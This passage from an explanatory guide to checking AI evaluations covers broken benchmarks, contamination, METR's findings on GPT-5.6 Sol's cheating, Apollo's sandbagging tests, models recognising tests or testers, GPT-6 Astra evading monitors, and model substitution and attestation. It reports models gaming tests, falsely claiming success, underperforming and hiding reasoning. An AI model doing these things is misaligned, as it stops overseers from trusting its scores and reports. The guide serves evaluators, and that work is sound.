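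So the model passed at least a third of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. It could have done this without cheating. One of OpenAI's four categories of fault is a test that checks too little, which lets an incomplete repair pass. Where a test was too strict, the model may have guessed the required detail or memorized it in training. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the agents and the engineers didn't always agree.

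The model's score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. If it passed every broken task, it solved 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 72%. If it passed only 75 broken tasks, it solved all the sound ones. The calculation therefore also doesn't show that the score of 80.3% is 10 points too high.

A checker who has the model's result on each task can replace that range with a single figure by rescoring the model on the sound tasks alone. Whoever decides which tasks to drop should not know which ones the model passed. Otherwise they may look hardest at its failures, and dropping mostly failed tasks raises the score. OpenAI's filter did use models' attempts and records of their failures, but its engineers first judged each task from the description, the tests and the original fix.

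### Whether anyone else confirms OpenAI's audits

OpenAI is evaluating tests that its own models take. It has a reason to find overly strict tests, because tests that reject correct work understate its models' ability. But it also reported lenient tests, which inflate scores, and it had to retract its own advice.

Other people had found similar faults earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* was posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February. It covers 100 randomly chosen tasks, and Claude, a model from an OpenAI competitor, did much of the analysis. Lenient tests were a very common problem. In one task meant to let people register without an email address, the tests still supplied an address every time. In another, a correct solution would fail the tests because the project's own code was wrong at the time. A commenter who had examined the whole benchmark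 estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

A forum post and a comment are modest evidence, but both support OpenAI's main conclusion, and neither came from OpenAI. They support the 30% figure less well, because OpenAI counts lenient tasks as broken while the commenter counted only unsolvable ones. The post also suggests that leniency is a bigger problem than OpenAI's agents found. The engineers, too, chose lenient tests as the most common fault more often than the agents did, for 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1%.

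Academic work on the older SWE-bench tasks also found lenient tests. *Position*, written by employees of the software vendor Tessl, cites a study in which 7.8% of the repairs that passed the benchmark failed tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% of repairs behaved differently from the original fix. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so 7.8% is the safer figure to quote.

### Contamination

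A model that was trained on a task can pass it by recalling the answer. OpenAI began to suspect this was happening when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a feature that the task description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning trace showed it recalling the feature from later releases of the software.

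To look for more cases, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each task, and let it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so after seeing only a task's identifying number. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for that. This kind of test can show that a model has seen a task, but not how much the exposure raised its score.

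A coding agent may also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a check in which the coding tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

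The suspicious successes made up about 55 points of the score, but the score fell by only 14 points in the sealed rerun. This suggests that the model could pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking anything up, though it may have remembered some of them from training, which sealing can't prevent. Subtracting all the suspicious successes, which would have left only 32%, would therefore have been a mistake. A checker who finds that an agent looked up answers should close off the source, run the test again and report both scores.

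Writing new tasks is the best way to prevent a model from answering from memory. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, it added a version of the test labelled June–August 2026 because it worried that the model might already have been exposed to older flaws. A lower score on new tasks points to contamination only if the new tasks are no harder than the old ones. To check this, a checker should have people, or a model that predates both sets, try both.

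Without a clean rerun, the checker can treat a contaminated score as an upper limit on what the model could do without help. If that score is still below a danger threshold, contamination gives no reason to doubt the pass. But the same score deserves little trust when a seller uses it to advertise what the model can do.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model is scored as successful without doing the intended work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. These estimates show how much reward hacking can matter.

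GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by hacking, and METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was worse. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts as cheating any success that comes from exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids, such as getting hold of hidden answers. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

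| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so widely partly because the long tasks determine where a model's success rate drops to half. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these tasks. If those attempts count as successes, the model may not clearly start to fail at any length tested, and METR has to extrapolate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest tasks at about a day of human work, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond anything METR tested. The ranking also depends on how cheating is counted. With a horizon of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6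 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Using this other evidence is reasonable, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

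#### Why the scoring rule belongs in the standard

Suppose Larkspur's evaluator had made only one run in the adapted harness, in which the agent completed 32 of 50 tasks, four of them by a shortcut. If the shortcuts count as failures, the agent scores 28 out of 50, or 56%, and passes because it is under the 60% limit. If they count as successes, it scores 64% and fails. If the evaluator drops those four tasks, it scores 28 out of 46, or 61%, and also fails. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the transcripts can therefore decide whether the agent passes, so the rule has to be in the standard, along with the limit and the harness.

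How to score tasks on which the agent took a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. Counting shortcuts as failures measures how often the agent does the job as instructed, which is what a customer usually wants to know. If the claim is that the agent stays below a danger limit, the same rule can favor the developer by understating the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without one. Counting shortcuts as successes is more cautious in that case, and sometimes more accurate, since breaking into the test environment may itself take hacking skill. Dropping the tasks assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it takes shortcuts mainly when a task is too hard for it, the remaining score will be too high.

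When time allows, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Otherwise it should give the score under all three rules, as METR did, and say which rule the standard requires.

All of this depends on noticing the shortcuts. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours excludes only the cheating METR detected, so undetected cheating would make it too high. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a checker who changes either should review the transcripts again. The model's own account is not reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that when Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

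### Refusals

In Larkspur's own test, its agent failed 23 of the 50 hacking tasks. If six of those failures were refusals, a version that never refused could complete 27 to 33 tasks, or 54% to 66%, and nobody could tell from the original score whether that version would stay under the limit.

Refusals are fairly easy to find because most models produce an explicit refusal. Some are less obvious. A content filter outside the model may return an empty answer, which a scorer could mistake for a technical fault, or a model may do the harmless part of a task and stop.

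When refusals lower a model's score on a capability test, the checker should run the test on a version that refuses less. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI such a version of GPT-5.5, along with one that represented the public release. CAISI's experts mostly used the release version and switched to the other when they met a refusal. If the developer won't supply a version that refuses less, the checker should report how many attempts ended in refusal and give the range of possible scores. When the claim is about safeguards, refusals should stay in the score because they are what the checker wants to measure.

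### Deliberate underperformance

A model might answer badly on purpose if it has learned that a high score would have consequences that conflict with its goals. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo gives the model a motive to fail and compares its answers with those it gives without the motive. In the tests of GPT-5.5, the model could learn from the context that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of the tests, with or without the motive. In a third, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't underperform in any of these tests.

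Apollo then read the reasoning traces. In the third test, 52% of the samples with the motive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and in some traces the model correctly identified it as a test for sandbagging. The figure was 0% without the motive, so the motive itself probably made the model suspect a test.

GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to underperform, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. The results slightly favour the first explanation. At most 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of these were among the 48% of samples where the model's reasoning showed little suspicion of a test, it was right in about 99% of those samples, which is about as well as it did overall. But this doesn't rule out suspicion that the model never put into words.

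It is becoming harder to rule out that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. Because OpenAI set out to provoke this, the result is evidence that Astra can do it, not that it does so routinely. Still, clean reasoning traces are weaker evidence for Astra than they were for earlier models.

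A model that tries to game a test may also misjudge what the test measures. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about this in about 70% of samples. Its wrong guesses could push the score in a direction that nobody would think to check. Even so, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

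No formula can correct a score for underperformance, but a checker can compare the score with results on related tasks where the model had no incentive to underperform, and investigate if it is oddly low. When the score is used to judge whether a model is below a danger limit, the checker should report it as a lower bound on the model's ability and avoid clearing the model on that score alone.

### Models that recognise the test or the tester

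Apollo's tests are finding more signs that models are aware of being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures include only awareness that the models expressed in writing. In one of its own audits, Anthropic chose the main examples from transcripts where the model didn't mention a test, but warned that this is far from enough to rule out awareness.

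Small details can reveal a test to the model. Some tests insert words into the model's own side of a conversation to see whether it will continue in the same way. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, could spot inserted text that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often drifted back to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the text had been inserted. A checker who relied on such a test could conclude that a model resists bad influence when the result was partly due to the model noticing the inserted text.

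#### The Transluce study

A model may also answer differently depending on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues with Transluce, tested this. Claude Code can show the model the email address of the user's account, so the researchers supplied 280 different identities and kept everything else the same. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude answered about 100 questions on each of four tasks: predicting whether it would stick to its choice in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading another answer and responding to a borderline request.

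The average effects were small. With the well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would stick to its choice than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused about equally often with both groups.

Some individuals produced much larger changes. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its choices fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. AI safety specialists made up 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest overall effects. The researchers found no evidence that any of the named people had sought this treatment.

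They then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The models rarely gave a reason. In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 1.5% of trials and a recognised user in 0.84%. Older models had mentioned the user more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of traces, compared with fewer than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

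The study has limits that matter to a checker. The researchers chose Claude models and tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot, so other combinations would probably show less. They mostly measured what the models said about themselves and how the models judged or answered short requests, not how well they did long tasks. In the pilot, tasks with more objective answers, such as deciding whether a transcript contained reward hacking, showed no effect. When the team repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, Askell fell to 45th place and other names had the largest effects, so the results don't support a general list of names to avoid.

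A coding score that depends on hidden tests is therefore probably safe from this problem. A test of whether a model is cautious with dangerous requests is more vulnerable, because an evaluator who logs in with a work address may get a slightly different model from the one a customer gets. The evaluator can remove names and addresses from the test environment and repeat part of the test from an ordinary account. That would reveal a large difference but not a small one. An evaluator would need about 17,000 independent attempts from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.5 percentage points in a pass rate near 50%.

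#### What to do with a clean result

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, draws a stronger conclusion. He told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced by random sampling of real conversations, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Records of real use are much harder for a model to recognise as a test, but they contain only the situations that users happened to create. A staged test can create a rare and dangerous situation, but the model may recognise it as a test. A checker who has to vouch for a model's behaviour should ask for both and investigate any difference between them.

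Clean results also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour so obviously, since this suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far fewer of these tendencies, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, a better record is weak evidence that the model behaves better until someone establishes how the developer achieved it. The improvement is probably real if the developer fixed the training tasks that rewarded cheating, but if it trained the model against its own monitors, the model may only have become better at hiding. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show which happened, because the checker would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

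## Reading a verification report

Most people who rely on a check see only the written report. Suppose Larkspur's evaluator reports only that "the coding agent averaged 63% on 50 hacking tasks". Six months later, Larkspur has updated the model, the evaluator has replaced some of the tasks, and a customer wants to know whether the finding still applies. Nobody can tell from the report, because it doesn't specify which version of the agent was tested or which version of the test was used.

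A report has to identify the evaluator, the standard, the system and the result precisely enough for a reader to distinguish each from similar ones. The evaluator should also record these identifiers in the log of every run, so that a reader who doubts a reported score, such as 63%, can trace it to the runs that produced it.

### The fields a report needs

| Field | What a reader cannot tell without it |
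|---|---|
| Claim | Which decision the result can inform |
| Model version, reasoning setting and safeguards | Whether the product on sale is the one the checker tested |
| Harness and its version | How much of the score is due to the model |
| Tools | Whether the model could look up answers, or lacked something its users have |
| Budget | Whether the model failed or ran out of tokens, time or attempts |
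| Task set and version | Whether two scores come from the same test |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, including shortcuts |
| Validity checks | Whether cheating, leaked answers or refusals moved the score |
| Margin of error | Whether a gap between two scores is more than chance |
| The checker's access | How much a clean result is worth |
| Funding and other ties | Whether the checker had a reason to be kind |
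| Redactions and approval rights | Whether the checker found nothing or the developer removed something |

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators recommends reporting most of the technical fields. It also recommends stating how each confirmed case of cheating or refusal affected the score, since readers learn very little from "we checked for reward hacking". But its list omits the checker's access, funding and redactions. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by members of the international network of government institutes, partly fills that gap by recommending that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. AEF-1's disclosures cover such relationships in more detail.

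A missing field matters most when the result is reassuring. If a report omits the agent's token budget, a successful attack still shows what the agent can do, but a failed attack may only mean that it ran out of tokens.

The name of a benchmark is often too vague to identify the task set. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI test results, traces the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to its source. The figure is the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, as the ranking site Artificial Analysis reported it. Comparing it with another model's score on the whole of MATH would mean comparing results from two different tests.

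Some details have to stay out of a public report. The AAIMES Network's post mentions question sets about weapons, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and test questions that would end up in the training data of later models. It suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. Larkspur's evaluator could tell the public how many hacking tasks it used and how it checked them, show the tasks to a government institute, and give Larkspur the full transcripts so it can fix the weaknesses. A public reader then has to trust that the tasks are good, so an account of who wrote and reviewed them matters more.

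These fields suit a test of a model. A report on how an organisation builds and uses a system also has to list whom the checker interviewed and which criteria the checker applied to which practices. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer interview questions, a rubric and a report template based on business accounting, with room for recommended improvements. They tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and interviewed six experts about it, so the evidence that it works is still early. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

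### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues measured how often public results come with the information a reader needs. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, listed what a report should contain, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles. They then used software to combine a community database of test results, machine-written descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models. The software matched the names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, and recorded which fields were empty. The combined data covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

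The study found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the roughly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark. That party was often an outsider, such as a leaderboard, rather than the model's developer. By the study's count, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Both a developer and an outsider had reported results for just 180 pairs, or about 0.4%, so readers can very rarely compare a developer's figure with somebody else's.

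At least one basic field needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of results, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once. For ordinary benchmarks, the only basic fields are the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and both the plan and the limits were missing from every agentic result. For the 180 pairs that both outsiders and developers had reported, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in 0.0%.

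When several parties do report on the same thing, their scores often disagree. The study counts a difference of more than 5% as a divergence. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% diverged. Of 181 groups of results in which different organisations reported on a metric, 94 (51.9%) diverged. Anyone who quotes one of these rates should say what it counts, because the two give such different impressions. The groups are also not a random sample, so the 51.9% rate is weak evidence about results that nobody has repeated.

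The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a test of 100 questions, two runs of a model that averages 80% could differ by more than five points up to a third of the time, even with nothing wrong in either run. Chance may explain some of the 94 disagreements. Others may come from differences in the prompt or harness, which readers can seldom check when the settings are missing.

Automatic extraction has probably made reporting look somewhat worse than it is. An empty field means the software found nothing in the places it searched. If a developer gave the temperature on page 90 of a system card and nobody entered it in the database, the field counts as missing. This may explain part of the gap between developers and outsiders. Developers often publish scores in blog posts and PDFs, while the database has converters for several common testing programs, which record such settings in a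 fixed place.

The problem is clearest in the study's figure for benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had only 3 of 28 fields filled in (10.7%). But the software had matched descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many of the fields for the other two thirds were almost bound to be empty. The corpus also overrepresents English-language tests and frontier-scale models, and it relies on what reporters say about their own relationship with the developer. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The general finding is safer, because a setting that specialist software can't find is not much use to a busy buyer either.

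### Whether the model in use is the model tested

A complete report can still mislead a buyer who doesn't get the model directly from its developer. Many companies sell access to models they did not develop, and they can save money through model substitution, which means answering some requests with a cheaper model or with a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. Substitution can also happen for innocent reasons, such as busy servers.

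Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the obvious ways of catching a seller who substitutes a different model. Asking the model its name worked poorly, because the seller can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Software trained to recognise a model's style distinguished compressed copies from originals about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its compressed copy 77.8%. A dishonest seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

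A more sensitive method compares the probabilities that the provider's model assigned to each word with those the auditor gets by running the genuine model. The two sets never match exactly, because different hardware and software produce small differences. The method also requires the provider to return the probabilities with the text, and four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not.

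*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers, though the auditor must have the weights of the model that the seller claims to provide. The auditor sends 200 requests and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprise at each token, which is higher for tokens that are rarer in that context, Hₜ is the average surprise expected from the claimed model, and σₜ² is the variance. Genuine answers should have a z near zero. Honest sellers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts the temperature until the scores in the batch balance out. It then counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

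The method gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits at each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the other three, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so an auditor can easily repeat it. But a clean result is weak evidence that a seller hasn't substituted a closely related model, and the method is designed to tolerate some compression because honest sellers compress models too. The researchers made the dishonest cases themselves by mixing answers from two models, and a seller who knew about the test might evade it.

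For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights can use this method. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses a different method to check relays, services that pass requests on to a model's provider. It builds a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference service and compares the relay with it. The comparison is only as reliable as the reference, so it would not detect changes made by the developer itself.

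### Hashes and signed logs

Statistical tests can only make substitution look more or less likely. An attestation can give firmer evidence, because it is a signed statement that a particular test on a particular system produced a particular result.

The simplest kind uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different code, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. Larkspur's evaluator could proceed like this:

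1. Before testing, it publishes the hash of its secret task set, which commits it to those tasks without revealing them.
2. Larkspur supplies the hash of the model's weights, and the evaluator calculates hashes of the harness and the scoring program.
3. After the test, the evaluator puts all the hashes and the result in one statement and signs it with a private digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
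4. The evaluator adds the statement to a public log that allows additions but no deletions.

Signing the statement and including hashes of the task set and the model takes almost no effort. The signature proves that the evaluator made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. If Larkspur later tells customers that the evaluator used easier tasks, the evaluator can give the original set to a referee, who recalculates its hash and compares it with the one in the statement. But the evaluator could have signed a false result. And if the evaluator reached the model through an API, it has to trust Larkspur that the hash belongs to the model that answered.

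### Tests in secure hardware

Secure hardware can remove the need to take Larkspur's word. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for running a test inside one:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
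2. The sealed area starts up from published software. The chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, using a key that cannot leave the chip.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
4. The sealed area runs the test and signs a statement that joins the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
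5. A customer who later uses the model in another sealed area can get a signed statement with each answer, confirming that it came from the model with that result.

The procedure suits two parties who don't trust each other, because the developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The last step would also deal with substitution if sellers agreed to offer it.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run language models. According to the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on the same number of unsealed processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, and the sealed prototype cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the gap between unsealed processors and the GPU.) Newer GPUs have a secure mode.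 Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in this mode and found that it was about 3% slower when handling 64 requests at once and about 15% slower when handling one.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The secure GPUs that Schnabl and colleagues considered in 2025 could not yet work together on one model, so they could not run the largest models. Because memory was limited, the team also had to test a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips.

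Coding agents pose a further difficulty because the prototype releases only a single overall result. This protects the questions, but nobody can read the transcripts to check for shortcuts. If the agent took any, the certified score would include the points it gained from them, unless the test program could detect shortcuts by itself. The harness and all the agent's tools would also have to run inside the sealed area, or the statement would not cover them.

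### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Checking the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies one type, the zkSNARK, to AI tests. The software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic steps. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer, showing that a model with a given hash produces that answer from the question. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights.

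The developer can generate the proofs after giving the answers, so customers don't have to wait. A customer can also challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model. Random challenges would deter the developer from substituting another model, and would take much less computation than proving every answer.

Even so, the method was far too slow for large models in 2024. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), one proof took 46 minutes to generate and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a proof for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of computing, which several machines could share. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of arithmetic steps. For a model with eight billion parameters, 32,000 times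 as many, a simple extrapolation gives almost three years per token. More specialised or more recent software may be much faster, but the speedup would have to be enormous to make the method practical for large models.

These methods prove what somebody ran, but not that it was worth running. Larkspur could have a quiz on the history of computing attested in secure hardware, and every hash and signature would be valid. They would also be valid if Larkspur's own subsidiary had written the test. South and colleagues accept that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". An attestation is most valuable to a reader who already has good reasons to trust the test and the checker but still worries that someone altered the result or changed the model.

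### A worked reading: METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good report to practise on because it is short and unusually frank. The table shows the six-slot sentence filled in from that post.

| Slot | What METR's post gives | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| X, checker | METR, under a standard non-disclosure agreement | Whether any of its evaluators had recent or planned jobs at OpenAI |
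| C, claim | The model could not fully automate AI research and is below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement | Whether METR chose this claim before testing |
| S, system | The final model and a "railfree" version, tested in METR's ReAct harness | Reasoning setting, harness version, tools and budget, and which version produced the scores |
| T, standard | The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR's rule that cheating counts as failure, and OpenAI's threshold | How long a time horizon would have counted against the claim |
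| A, access | API access with raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex, answers to a questionnaire, and information about internal incidents | How long METR had, and which benchmark scores OpenAI shared |
| R, result | Estimates of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts, and a judgement that the claim holds | How many attempts involved cheating, and how METR detected them |

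METR examined the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is below OpenAI's Critical threshold and believes it, but mainly because of evidence other than its own test. Someone who saw only the headline "METR clears GPT-5.6 Sol" wouldn't know what METR based its conclusion on.

METR accepts access to AI companies' models and free use of them, but no payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which sets out these terms, lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen. So METR's published evaluations of models from the leading American companies have depended on cooperation that the companies could withdraw.

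The approval terms need the most careful reading. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The post includes findings unfavorable to OpenAI, such as the amount of cheating, so heavy censorship of it is unlikely, but later posts could still be censored.

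A reader can rely on the finding that the model often cheated, since METR describes examples and neither party had an obvious reason to invent them. The 11.3-hour figure is much less useful, because a buyer can't use it to predict how the model will perform in another harness. METR could probably supply the missing settings in a short email.

The row for the standard would be harder to fill in. Even if METR had published every setting and measured the time horizon exactly, a reader wouldn't know how many hours would put a model over the Critical threshold. The judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol is below the threshold therefore rests on METR's expertise, and a second evaluator with the same data could reasonably disagree.

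## Deciding whether more capable systems need more outside checking

Some people conclude from cases like METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol that powerful models need outside checks more than ever, while others conclude that such checks can no longer establish much. The two sides are often making different claims.

One claim is that outside checking becomes more valuable as systems become more capable, because each check prevents more harm on average. Another is that it becomes harder, because a checker needs more time, skill or access to reach the same confidence. A third is that it becomes less feasible, meaning that no existing checker could reach that confidence with the staff, money and access available. These claims can all be true at once, but they have different implications. A harder check may still be well worth paying for, provided that some checker can do it.

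### What a check is worth

A simple formula shows how the claims fit together:

value of a check = p × d × a × L − C.

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious fault its developer has missed, d is the chance that the checker finds it, and a is the chance that somebody acts on the finding in time. L is the loss they avoid by acting, and C is the cost of the check, including any damage the testing does.

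The table applies the formula to Larkspur's current coding agent and to a more capable successor. All the figures are invented.

| | Current agent | Successor, check still works | Successor, check mostly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a missed fault (p) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the checker finds it (d) | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| Chance somebody acts in time (a) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million |
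| Cost (C) | $0.3 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Value of the check | $0.18 million | $2.2 million | −$0.52 million |

The successor could do ten times as much damage. In the middle column, the checker finds faults less often and charges more than three times as much, but the check is still worth about twelve times what it was, after the fee. In the last column, detection has fallen to a tenth of its old level, so the check prevents the same expected loss as before, and the higher fee is more than that loss. With these figures, checking the successor pays for itself only if the checker finds a fault at least 12.5% of the time.

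Nobody knows the values for a frontier model, and p is the most uncertain, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. People who want more checking usually focus on L, while sceptics usually focus on d. Both sides tend to neglect a, although a developer can raise it fairly cheaply by signing a contract beforehand under which certain findings delay a release.

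There is modest evidence that developers respond to outside findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR would probably have disagreed based on that report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, made the conclusion more believable. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, so the check apparently affected the document, though changing a report is easier than holding back a product.

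### Why the value probably rises

The simplest argument for more outside checking of more capable systems is that the same fault does more damage in them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes this argument about the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable but equally misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is speculative, but even if his damage estimate is a hundred times too high, checking becomes more valuable as long as the chance of detecting a fault doesn't fall as fast as the possible loss grows.

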